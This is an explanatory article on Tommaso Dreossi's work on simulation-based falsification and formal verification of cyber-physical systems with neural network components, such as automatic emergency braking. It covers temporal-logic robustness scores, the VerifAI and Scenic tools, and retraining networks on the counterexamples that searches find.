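# Tommaso Dreossi on verified AI and the limits of formally verifying learning systems

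## Tommaso Dreossi's work and the ideas it builds on

Tommaso Dreossi is a computer scientist who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s on finding failures in cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software senses and controls physical processes. His usual example was a car that relies on a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, to recognise what is in front of it. He and his co-authors argued that engineers should judge a learned component by its effect on the whole machine in its surroundings, because they can learn little about safety from the component's error rate alone. They also argued that when nobody can prove the whole machine safe, engineers should search for its failures in simulation, guided by a precise statement of the requirement it must meet.

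In a car with automatic emergency braking, a neural network checks camera pictures for obstacles, and a controller uses the results to decide whether to brake. Suppose the network misses a stopped lorry for half a second. At 200 metres the mistake is harmless, because the network corrects it in the next few pictures. At 20 metres and 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about seven metres in that half second and may no longer have room to stop. A count of misread pictures does not distinguish between these two mistakes. A proof that the car always stops in time would have to cover every picture the camera might take and every way the traffic might behave.

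### Career and publications

Dreossi first worked on proving properties of systems. He took a master's degree in 2012 and a doctorate in 2016, according to the University of Udine's profile *Tommaso Dreossi*; the doctorate was joint with what is now Université Grenoble Alpes. His thesis, *Reachability Computation and Parameter Synthesis for Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2016), deals with systems that change according to polynomial equations. Reachability computation finds a region that contains every state such a system can reach. If the region contains no dangerous states, the system is safe. Parameter synthesis chooses a system's adjustable constants so that it meets a requirement. Dreossi's algorithm for this is conservative, so it may exclude constants that would work but does not include any that fail. He implemented both methods in a tool called Sapo.

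By then he was also working on testing at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble. In *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, Dreossi, Dang and colleagues (2015) looked for bugs in hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches of mode, as an engine and its control software do. Their industrial test case was a powertrain controller. Thao Dang was one of his two thesis supervisors, and three of the other authors worked at Toyota's technical center.

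At Berkeley he extended this kind of testing to machines with learned parts. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applied it to emergency braking. Two conference papers followed in 2018, one of them on retraining networks with the failures found by a search. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) packaged the methods as a software toolkit. The last of these papers, the journal article *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Seshia, Jha and Dreossi, 2020), came out after he had moved to Amazon Search. He has since left the field for biology. An undated staff profile on insitro's website, *Tommaso Dreossi*, lists him as a Staff Machine Learning Scientist who builds machine learning systems for the company's modelling of neurological disease.

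Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley professor, co-authored all of Dreossi's Berkeley papers. The toolkit paper lists Dreossi, Daniel Fremont and Shromona Ghosh as equal contributors. So there is no good way to tell which arguments started with Dreossi, and it is safest to treat the two positions as the group's.

Dreossi is the sole author of one statement, the abstract of a talk titled *Systematic Analysis, Testing, and Improvement of CPSML* (the group's shorthand for cyber-physical systems with machine learning components). The programme of the Federated Logic Conference, FLOC (2018), lists the talk for 13 July 2018 at the RV4RISE workshop, with the same abstract and a slightly different title. The abstract describes a generator that makes synthetic road pictures by varying a small number of features. Dreossi runs the pictures through an image-recognition network, collects the ones it gets wrong,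 and adds those to the training set to make the network more accurate. He places the search for these errors "in the system-level context", which summarises the first of the two positions. The abstract contains no argument about the limits of proof, so the co-authored papers are the only evidence of his position on that.

Dreossi also co-authored two later papers, and the first shows that he had not given up on proof. In *Parameter synthesis of polynomial dynamical systems*, Casagrande, Dang and colleagues (2022) return to the subject of his thesis. They object that engineers usually tune parameters by heavy simulation, which does not ensure that the resulting system is correct, and they offer a method that does. This is consistent with the Berkeley papers, because the method requires the system to be described by polynomial equations, and a driving simulator with a neural network inside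 does not provide them. The second paper, *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023), extends a language for describing simulated scenes and is part of his work on testing.

None of these works takes a position on large language models or the risks of general-purpose AI, and no statement by Dreossi on either has been found. Any view on these subjects attributed to him would be an extrapolation.

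### Proof and falsification

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) launched the "Verified AI" agenda, whose goal is AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance that they meet mathematical requirements. It describes the standard set-up, in which a verifier takes three inputs: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment, and a property Φ that the two together must satisfy. For the braking car, *S* covers the mechanics, the controller, the camera and the network, while *E* covers the road and whatever is on it. Φ might be a minimum gap between the car and the obstacle.

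*S* and *E* run together as a closed loop, written *S*‖*E*. The car's actions change what its camera sees next, which in turn changes what the car does. The verifier checks whether *every* run of *S*‖*E* satisfies Φ and answers YES or NO. A NO usually comes with a counterexample, a run that violates Φ, and some tools supply a proof with a YES. Either answer applies only to the models, so if *E* leaves out fog, a YES gives no assurance about fog.

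The word "every" makes the two answers very unequal. One bad run establishes a NO, while a YES has to account for all the runs there are, usually infinitely many. Falsification goes after the NO only. In the definition that Dreossi and colleagues use for the braking work, the task is to find a starting state and a sequence of inputs that together produce a run violating the requirement. All it needs is a simulator, which takes the state *x* at one moment, the input *u* and a time step *h*, and returns the next state:

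x(t + h) = sim(x(t), u(t), h)

The search doesn't require knowing the formula behind *sim*, so *sim* can contain a neural network, or a supplier's code that the car maker has never seen.

However, a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. Suppose one scene in a thousand makes the car fail, and an engineer simulates a thousand scenes drawn at random. The chance of missing the failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. A guided search should find failures more often than random sampling does. But because it does not draw scenes at random, this calculation does not apply, and it is harder to turn a search that finds nothing into a probability.

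Proof methods can confirm that a system is safe but may be unable to confirm a bug, while falsifiers have the opposite limitation. The abstract of a seminar in the Isaac Newton Institute's *Trusted Autonomous Systems* describes reachability algorithms that compute constraints enclosing all of a system's trajectories. The enclosure is normally somewhat larger than the set of actual trajectories. If it shows the gap staying above 6 metres, the car is certain to keep its 5 metres. If it shows the gap dipping to 4.5, the engineer cannot tell whether the car would get that close or the enclosure is too loose. The speaker proposed combining the two methods, using the enclosure to rule out parts of the search space before the falsifier starts.

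Dreossi and his co-authors chose falsification because their models had highly non-linear dynamics and even black-box components. For such models, they write, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". This is a practical judgement about a class of models, and they offer no theorem that learning systems cannot be proved correct.

Seshia and colleagues apply "formal verification" to any technique that uses some aspect of formal methods, including best-effort searches for violations in simulation. Dreossi and colleagues similarly describe their toolkit as doing "simulation-based verification". Under a stricter usage that reserves "verification" for proof, the toolkit does falsification. The stricter usage is better for judging what a result is worth, because readers who see the word "verified" will probably assume that someone has ruled out failure.

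### Giving each run a score

A computer can only check Φ if someone writes it exactly. Dreossi and his co-authors mostly use signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. The basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance is more than 5 metres". The language joins them with "and" and "not", and with the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can carry a time window. The requirement in the 2017 braking paper is that the distance to the obstacle always stays above 5 metres. For a run lasting *T* seconds, with *d*(*t*) as the distance at time *t*, it becomes

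G[0,T] (d(t) > 5)

where G, for "globally", means "always". The 2020 article has the same example with 2 metres in place of 5. How much room is enough is the engineer's decision, and the logic only makes the decision precise.

A formula like this sorts runs into good and bad. It also yields a number, the robustness value (usually written ρ), which measures how far a run is from violating the requirement. Dreossi and colleagues gave the recipe in 2015. For an inequality such as *x* > 2, the value at a given moment is simply *x*(*t*) − 2. For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two values. "Always" works like a long chain of "ands", one for each moment, so its value is the smallest margin over the whole run:

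ρ = minimum of d(t) − 5, over all t from 0 to T

Here are two invented runs of the braking car, with one reading per second.

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 40 | 28 | 18 | 11 | 8 | 7.5 | |
| Run A, margin (m) | 35 | 23 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| Run B, distance (m) | 40 | 28 | 17 | 9 | 4.2 | 3.8 | |
| Run B, margin (m) | 35 | 23 | 12 | 4 | −0.8 | −1.2 | **−1.2** |

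Run A satisfies the requirement with 2.5 metres to spare. In Run B the car never touches the obstacle, but it violates the requirement to stay 5 metres clear by 1.2 metres. The result depends only on the smallest margin during the run, so 35 metres of margin at the start doesn't make up for the violation.

An "eventually" requirement is met if its condition holds at any one moment, so its robustness value is the largest margin reached during the run. Vin and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that must cover more than a third of a room within five minutes. Its value is the best coverage it reaches in that time, minus one third. They scattered between 0 and 16 toys on the floor and ran 25 simulations for each number of toys. The average robustness value fell as the number of toys increased, and with 16 toys up to 44 per cent of the runs violated the requirement.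 Here they used the value to measure how quickly performance declines as a room gets harder to clean.

Its main use is in search. The run depends on things the tester can set, such as the car's starting speed and the obstacle's position and colour. Each choice of settings gives a run with its own value of ρ, so finding a bug means finding settings that push ρ below zero, which is a minimisation problem. In *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues describe encoding a requirement as a cost function in this way as a recent advance in the field. Seshia later called it "Verification as Optimization" on a slide.

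The number helps because a pass or fail result alone doesn't indicate where to search next. If the car passes at 12 metres per second with ρ = 2.5 and at 13 with ρ = 1.1, the drop is a reason to try 14 next. The search can stop at the first negative value, because that run is a counterexample.

The search can also get stuck. Dreossi and colleagues warned in 2015 that pursuing low robustness values can lead to a local minimum that is still positive, where every small change to the settings makes the run safer but the real failure lies elsewhere. A tester who stopped there would see only passing runs and get a wrong impression of the system. Their solution was to make the search explore new states as well. The program keeps a tree of the states it has visited. At each step it picks a target, choosing the region partly by how evenly the visited states cover the space. It then takes the state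 with the lowest robustness among the visited states nearest to the target and simulates a little further from there.

This means scoring runs that have not finished. If the requirement is that *x* stay above 1 from second 10 to second 20, and the simulation has reached second 15, the smallest margin so far is an upper limit on the final score. Once that margin is negative, the requirement has been violated, and the program can report this without simulating the last five seconds. The tree also lets the program change the inputs partway through a run, whereas the existing tools fixed them at the start. On some examples, the method beat S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool. The method requires being able to put the system back into any state and read that state in full. Both are easy enough in a simulator, but the 2015 paper acknowledges that they are often difficult or impossible in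 a physical test.

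## Why a learned component should be judged inside the whole system

To prove that a network correctly recognises pedestrians, someone first has to define "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, and nobody knows how to do that. The definition would have to sort every possible image, and a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values. Engineers train networks on examples because they have no such rule. Dreossi and colleagues call verifying learned components a "somewhat ill-posed problem", partly because there is no agreed definition of a correct component, and they find perception especially tricky.

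Labelled test pictures give the right answer for those pictures only, so they don't supply the definition. It is also unclear which pictures the definition should cover, since most arrays of pixels are noise that no camera will ever record. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. Engineers instead verify the network on small regions around the training examples.

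*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network, a "specification network", to use in place of the missing definition. A verifier can then compare the two networks. But the proof shows only that they agree, so the check still passes if both mistake a pedestrian for a signpost. The paper also suggests that regulators might one day provide the reference networks, though an official definition could still be wrong.

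The requirement for the whole car avoids this problem because it concerns only distances, so a program can check a run against it without analyzing any images.

### Ranking errors by their effect

The 2018 conference version of *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* makes the same point about adversarial examples as the lorry example, in which a miss is harmless at 200 metres and dangerous at 20. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network mislabels them. Much of the research looked for any alteration that changed the label. Seshia and colleagues reply that "not all misclassifications are made equal", and they show two road pictures that the image-recognition network Inception-v3 got wrong. In one, the car ahead is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, the car is close and slightly on the wrong side of the road.

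Dreossi and his co-authors recommend searching for errors by changing features of the scene, such as the position of a car, before trying arbitrary changes to pixels. They also recommend prioritizing errors that make the whole system violate its requirement.

In the 2020 revision, Seshia and colleagues add that robustness to pixel-level changes is "not necessary" when the resulting errors cause no system failure. Engineers can then focus on the errors that do, which helps most on small devices with little computing power. This reasoning is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to show that an error causes no system failure, because a simulation search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

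The ranking also depends on the requirement. A rule about the gap ahead doesn't penalize false alarms, so a car that brakes hard for every shadow satisfies it, even if the braking endangers the driver behind. An engineer can add a rule against needless braking, but only if they anticipate the problem.

### The region of uncertainty

The 2017 braking paper turns the ranking into a procedure. The obstacle is the size of the input space, which combines every starting speed and distance with every possible picture. Dreossi and colleagues deal with the two parts separately:

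1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right. Simulate the car over the range of speeds and distances, and record the set U⁺ of settings in which it meets the requirement.
2. Do the same with an imaginary network that is always wrong, and record the set U⁻.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. What remains, U⁺ \ U⁻, is the region of uncertainty.
4. Generate pictures of scenes from that region, run the real network on them, and collect the ones it misclassifies.
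5. Return those cases to the full simulation, with the real network in place, and check whether the car now violates the requirement. If it doesn't, update the region and repeat until a failure turns up or the computing budget runs out.

The first three steps need no images, so the simulator has to cover only speed and distance. Settings outside U⁺ lead to a violation even with perfect perception, while those inside U⁻ are safe even with a useless network. In the remaining settings, called the region of uncertainty, the outcome depends on the network's output.

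Searching through raw pixels in step 4 would be impractical, so Dreossi and colleagues search a semantic feature space, which describes the scene by a few meaningful quantities. Their space is a cube with three coordinates, each from 0 to 1: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance, and the brightness of the picture. A function γ turns each point of the cube into a road picture. At γ(0, 0, 0) the car is close, on the left and in dim light, and at γ(1, 1, 1) it is far away, on the right and in bright light. The distance coordinate links the picture to the braking simulation, so that 0.2 stands for 40 metres. The user had to define this link by hand and also chose the three features. The search cannot find a failure that needs fog or a cyclist, because no point in the cube represents either.

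They sample the cube with a lattice sequence, in which the *i*-th of *m* points is

(i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂})

where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and the braces mean "keep only the fractional part". Points chosen this way cover the cube more evenly than random draws, which leave clumps and gaps. The program runs the network on 1,000 such pictures and interpolates between the results, which gives an approximate map of where the network fails. On 300 fresh pictures the map disagreed with the real network 8.7 per cent of the time for AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, and 17.3 per cent for Inception-v3. With error rates like these, the map can suggest where to look, but step 5 still has to confirm each failure.

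### The braking results

The simulated car has radar with a range of 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relies on the camera and the network, and if the network detects an obstacle, the braking system goes into warning mode. The car ahead is stationary. The experiment requires only that the distance between the cars never falls to zero, so the robustness value is the smallest gap in metres.

The map for AlexNet showed a weakness in the middle of the road. The network usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one between the lanes, and Dreossi and colleagues suspect that it had seen too few pictures of that kind in training. They tried such pictures in the region of uncertainty, with the brightness at 0.2 throughout:

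| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Sideways position of car ahead | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5 (middle) | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 (middle) | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0 (right) | +9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 (middle) | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 (left) | +12.41 |

The second and third rows have the same speed and distance. Shifting the lead car to the right, where the map predicts that AlexNet will recognise it, turns a collision into a stop with 9 metres to spare. This is good evidence that the network's error causes the crash. Other errors did no harm, such as the misclassification at 28 mph and 50 metres, where the robustness value was still +9.93.

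A gap of −24.60 metres presumably means that the simulated car drove on through the obstacle, so large negative values do not measure the severity of a crash. It is also odd that the car crashed at all, since ordinary brakes can stop a car from 25 mph in about ten metres and the radar detects the obstacle from 30 metres away. Part of the fault therefore probably lies in the controller, or in the way the model combines the camera with the radar. This supports judging the whole system, because testing AlexNet alone would have revealed only the network's errors.

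Inception-v3 did better on these pictures, but the sampling found an isolated error surrounded by correct answers. The error occurred at a distance of 4.88 metres, well inside radar range, where the braking system does not use the network. From that distance, the simulated car collided at any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, even with perfect perception, so the error made no difference to safety. The other close-range Inception-v3 error, in the 2018 article, is weaker evidence than it looks, because Seshia and colleagues write only that it could "potentially" cause a violation.

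The share of harmless errors was different in a second experiment. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy on validation pictures. They varied the cow's position and rotation and the strength of the red in the picture. Most of the misclassified pictures they then simulated led to a collision. Here the brakes depended on the network alone, with no radar as a backup. The share of harmless errors therefore depends on the rest of the system, and nobody can determine it from the network alone.

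Neither experiment measures how much work the decomposition saves. Dreossi and colleagues do not report how many simulations an ordinary search would have needed to find the same AlexNet failures, and they did not use the two imaginary networks in the cow experiment.

### The case for verifying networks on their own

There are useful properties of a network that engineers can write down exactly. The main one is robustness, which here means stability under small changes to the input and is separate from the robustness value of a run. In the definition that Cordeiro and colleagues give, a network *f* is robust around a known input x̂ if, for every input *x*,

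‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

If *x* differs from the known picture by no more than ε, the output must change by no more than δ. This property doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, because the known picture serves as the reference. But it covers only pictures within ε of the known one, and a network that gives the same wrong answer for all of them satisfies it.

Some networks also have inputs with a clear physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses networks that take five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and output one of five pieces of advice. Its engineers could write a rule that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". So the argument that correctness can't be defined applies to perception, but not to every learned component.

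A proof about a network can also be reused in any machine that runs the same network under the same conditions. The region of uncertainty, however, depends on the particular controller, brakes and radar, so the engineer has to compute it again if the supplier changes the controller.

Security is another reason to judge a learned component inside the whole system. An attacker can go beyond natural changes in position and brightness, and can present a misleading pattern at the moment when an error would do the most harm. When an attack is possible, how often an error occurs in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

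Verification tools for single networks have improved greatly. The leading ones take a whole set of inputs, such as every picture within ε of a given one, and compute upper and lower bounds on what each layer can output. If the bounds on the last layer rule out a wrong label, the tool has proved that no input in the set gets that label. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and checks each one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Two researchers built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent.

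The networks are still mostly small, or the properties being verified are narrow. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which involve changing a single pixel. The vision transformers, a more complicated design, have at most 76,000 parameters because the people who proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible. The object detector works on 52-by-52-pixel images.

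Training a network to be provable also reduces its accuracy. One such network in the competition correctly classifies 57.2 per cent of the small pictures in a standard test set. When each colour value may shift by up to 8 steps out of 255, verification can guarantee the correct answer for 35.5 per cent. For a shift of up to 2 steps, the figures for a similar network are 83.5 and 66.0 per cent.

The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, but only one from the winner. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer running the network rounds its results, so a proof may not hold for the running code.

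One of the competition's benchmarks comes close to what Dreossi and his co-authors wanted. It joins a network that generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance to a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance over a small range of these inputs. This gives perception an exact specification over a semantic feature space, and the proof covers every point in the range, not just a sample. However, the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, so it does not show that the result holds for pictures from a real camera.

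Seshia, Dreossi and colleagues describe their approach as "prioritizing" semantic changes and say that arbitrary ones are still worth considering "with a security mind set". A year later, *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gave one definition that covers both kinds of search. An adversarial input must belong to a set of allowed inputs, satisfy a limit on its distance from the original, and produce a specified bad effect. That effect is a wrong label in a pixel-level attack, and a run that violates the system's requirement in the braking car example. The 2017 method can also use other people's techniques in step 4, as long as they find misclassifications.

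In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues also want engineers to consider the whole system, but they add that it is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe. This is too strict if a "safe" component must never err, because a car can stop in time even after misreading an image. The two groups agree if a safe component can make errors that the rest of the system compensates for, though the engineer still has to find out which errors the system can handle.

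### Whether "always wrong" is the worst case

Seshia and colleagues write that the region of uncertainty contains all the environment behaviours that could lead to system failure when the component malfunctions. This is true only if no network is worse for the car than one that is always wrong. The objection that follows is an inference from the definitions and does not come from any of the papers.

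If a camera takes *n* pictures during a run and the network can be right or wrong about each, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of error. The method tries two of them, one in which the network is always right and one in which it is always wrong.

Imagine a controller designed not to react to flickering labels. Each time the label changes, the controller holds the car's speed until the label has stayed the same for half a second. If the settled label is "obstacle", it brakes. If it is "clear", the controller relies on the radar and brakes at 30 metres. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle 60 metres away, and needs 15 metres to stop once it brakes.

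With perfect perception, the car travels 7.5 metres while the timer runs, then brakes and stops 37.5 metres short of the obstacle. If the network is always wrong, the label settles on "clear", the radar triggers the brakes at 30 metres, and the car stops 15 metres short. But if the label changes every 0.4 seconds, the timer never reaches half a second. The car never brakes, and it hits the obstacle at full speed after four seconds.

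This starting condition belongs to both U⁺ and U⁻, so subtraction removes it from the region of uncertainty and the method would not sample any pictures there. Flickering labels are also plausible, because AlexNet's map has areas of success next to areas of failure, and a car ahead that drifts across the road would pass from one to the other. The AlexNet tests could not have revealed the problem, because each paired a starting speed and distance with only one generated picture.

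The region is complete if the controller is monotone, meaning that changing a correct label to a wrong one never increases the smallest gap. A simple system that brakes whenever it detects an obstacle may well be monotone, but an engineer would have to check, and Dreossi and colleagues do not report doing so. Monotonicity is more doubtful for controllers with timers, filters or memory.

The 2017 paper already contains a partial remedy. Dreossi and colleagues note that the always-wrong analysis is optional, and that without it the whole of U⁺ becomes the region to examine. Skipping the analysis restores the missing case but enlarges the search, and the simulator must then feed the network a new picture at each step. Another option is to let the search choose the labels directly, before any real network is involved. At ten pictures a second, a four-second run has 40 labels and about a trillion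 possible patterns, which is too many to simulate one by one, so the engineer again needs a guided search.

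## Searching for failures where proof is out of reach

A proof about a machine requires an exact description of what each part does. Dreossi and his co-authors had no such description for the systems they studied. They point to the non-linear dynamics, the black-box parts, the vast number of possible images and the programming languages involved. Engineers often build these systems in C, C++ or Simulink, a graphical tool for modelling controllers, without a clear mathematical definition of what the resulting program does. Simulation doesn't need that definition because it only involves running the program.

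Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) were just as pessimistic about verifying the network alone. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, they wrote that showing that a network always detects a particular object had become "practically impossible". The proof tools of the time worked only on certain kinds of network and scaled poorly to large ones. Today's tools are better, but they still mostly prove that a network's output is stable under small changes to its input, which is a much weaker guarantee than always detecting a car.

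The 2019 paper on VerifAI, the group's software toolkit, presents simulation as a "pragmatic choice". Dreossi and colleagues treat the simulator as a black box so that the toolkit works with the range of simulators companies already use. But each simulation gives information about only one run, whereas a method that could read the equations might rule out thousands at once. The group planned to add such methods later. Search is also useful because each failure it finds is a specific run that an engineer can replay and that may supply pictures for retraining the network.

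### How VerifAI runs a search

The user supplies a runnable model of the system, a description of the scenes it may meet, and a requirement. VerifAI then repeats these steps:

1. A sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, such as a set of car positions, a colour and a cruising speed.
2. VerifAI sends these settings to the simulator, which runs the closed loop and returns a record of what happened.
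3. A monitor scores the record. By default it uses metric temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic.
4. If the run violates the requirement, VerifAI adds its settings to an error table, which has one row per counterexample and one column per feature.
5. The sampler picks the next point, in some cases using the scores so far.

The simplest way to describe the scenes is to give each feature a range or a list of values. This breaks down when the features depend on each other. If a program places a dozen cars independently at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, deals with this problem. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, describe programs like this one:

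```
ego = Car
Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera. The second puts another car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side, with every position equally likely. Neither line specifies a direction, so both cars face along the road by default. The user can add conditions that every scene must satisfy, or that must hold with at least a given probability. A "mutate" command adds random noise to the objects' positions and directions, which is useful for exploring scenes similar to a known failure.

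To produce a scene, Scenic makes all the random choices, then discards the result and tries again if it breaks a condition. This could go on forever if the conditions are impossible to satisfy. Removing unworkable positions beforehand, such as those where a car would stick out over the kerb, can cut the number of attempts to a third or less. The scenarios Fremont and colleagues tried needed at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds. The original language described a scene at a single moment, but a later version, *Scenic* (2020), also covers how cars and people behave over time.

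### Choosing the next scene

VerifAI has passive samplers, which ignore the scores, and active ones, which use them. Uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence are both passive. The Halton sequence spreads points evenly. Its values for the first feature come from writing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in base 2, reversing the digits and putting them after the binary point. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, so later points keep falling into the gaps. The second feature uses base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, and each further feature uses another prime number.

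One of the active methods, cross-entropy sampling, starts with a probability distribution over the settings and shifts it towards those that scored worst. The other, Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical model that predicts the score at untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In the version that Dreossi and Ghosh's group used in 2017, the next setting is the *u* that minimises

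μ(u) − √β · σ(u)

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty and β controls how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose √β is 2. A setting near earlier bad runs has a predicted score of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, which gives 0.6. A setting in an unexplored area has a predicted score of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5, which gives 0. The search tries the unexplored one, although its predicted score is better, because it might conceal a much worse result.

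Active samplers quickly find more failures similar to those already found, while passive samplers find a more varied set. Active samplers are the natural choice for finding one bug, but an engineer who wants to know how common failures are still needs random sampling.

### Orange cars and falling poles

In the best-known VerifAI example, a simulated car has to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when the estimate falls below 15 metres. The car must keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot the new lane. Dreossi and colleagues let the search vary the position and direction of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the moving car.

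The search found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange. The moving car then changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down car. A test engineer would probably not think to try an orange car behind orange cones, so this is a good example of why automatic search is useful. However, the paper does not say how many runs the search took or how many random sampling would have needed, so it gives no figures to support the claim that active samplers find such failures efficiently.

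A second example recreated a March 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car at a junction. Stopped traffic had hidden the two cars from each other. The group sampled random variations of the scene to work out how early a "smart intersection" would have to warn the self-driving car, but they do not report the answer.

They also tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. It had trained for 100,000 episodes and seemed reliable. VerifAI varied the cart's starting position and rotation, and the pole's mass and length. The network failed in 38 of 1,000 settings.

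The 3.8 per cent failure rate is hard to interpret because the paper gives two accounts of how VerifAI chose the settings. The figure caption describes them as randomly sampled, but according to the text, the reward function guided the sampling. If they were random, the failure rate over the chosen ranges is probably between about 3 and 5 per cent. If the search was guided, it may have concentrated on the bad settings, and 3.8 per cent could be well above the true rate. Either way, the rate applies only to the ranges the testers picked. Wider ranges with heavier poles might give a much higher rate, and nobody has shown that a real cart would meet these settings equally often. The result does establish that the controller can fail, with 38 examples of how.

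### Retraining on the failures

The failures that a search finds can also be used to retrain the network. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) searched for pictures that a network got wrong, added them to its training set and trained it again. The network was squeezeDet, which draws boxes around the cars in a picture. Their generator pasted one to three cars onto a road background, using 36 car models and 35 backgrounds, and adjusted features such as brightness and contrast. Because the generator placed the cars, the researchers knew the correct boxes for every picture.

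They measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall, the share of real cars that it finds. After training on 1,500 pictures, squeezeDet scored about 98 per cent on both for 750 ordinary test pictures. Its average precision on counterexamples from the same generator was about 60 per cent, largely because a picture counted as a counterexample only if precision or recall on it was below 75 per cent. Uniform random sampling gives a better indication of the failure rate, with 103 failures in 10,000 attempts, or about 1 per cent.

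The group then added 750 counterexamples to the training set and tested the network on new ones. Average precision rose by 14 to 16 percentage points, depending on the sampler. Standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures, raised it by 5 points. Recall rose by about 14 points for three of the four samplers but by only 6 for cross-entropy, perhaps because its counterexamples were too similar to each other.

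The retrained networks saw 750 new scenes, while standard augmentation only altered old ones, so some of the gain may come from new scenes of any kind. A control with 750 ordinary new pictures would have settled this, but the comparison lacked one. All the pictures were synthetic, and the group left real photographs to future work.

The group used the error table to direct the search. It restricted the sampler to the car models and backgrounds that recurred most often in the table and found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, about three times as many as uniform sampling. Retraining on 250 of these pictures worked about as well as retraining on 750 counterexamples from the other samplers.

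The table is less convincing as an explanation of failures. After analyzing 500 counterexamples, the group concluded that the network "does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". The pattern behind this conclusion occurred 13 times, and the group does not report how often the network handled the same combination correctly. For numerical features such as brightness, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. They first explain that a feature with a large value in that direction hardly matters, because the network fails whatever the feature is set to. But when they find large values for the car's sideways position and for brightness, they conclude that the network is sensitive to both. This contradicts their earlier explanation, which fits the method better.

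Fremont and colleagues got more reliable explanations by writing Scenic programs that varied some features of a picture and kept the rest fixed. They started with a picture of one car that squeezeDet had reported as three. Changing only the background left precision at about 50 per cent, while changing the car's model and colour raised it to 80. Further tests suggested that the car's closeness and the angle of view contributed to the failure. The group then replaced a tenth of the training set with varied pictures of close cars. Precision on ordinary test pictures rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, while recall fell by about a percentage point. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed picture, precision fell to 78.7 per cent, presumably because the network overfitted to that picture.

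In the same paper, Fremont and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of a 5,000-picture training set with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Average precision on such scenes rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent, with no loss on ordinary scenes. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Rising search cost as evidence

If retraining removes failures, the next search should take longer. Dreossi and colleagues tested this by repeating the cycle with uniform random sampling. The table shows precision on each round's new counterexamples, before and after the best retraining in that round.

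| Round | Search time | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 hours | 0.70 | 0.82 |
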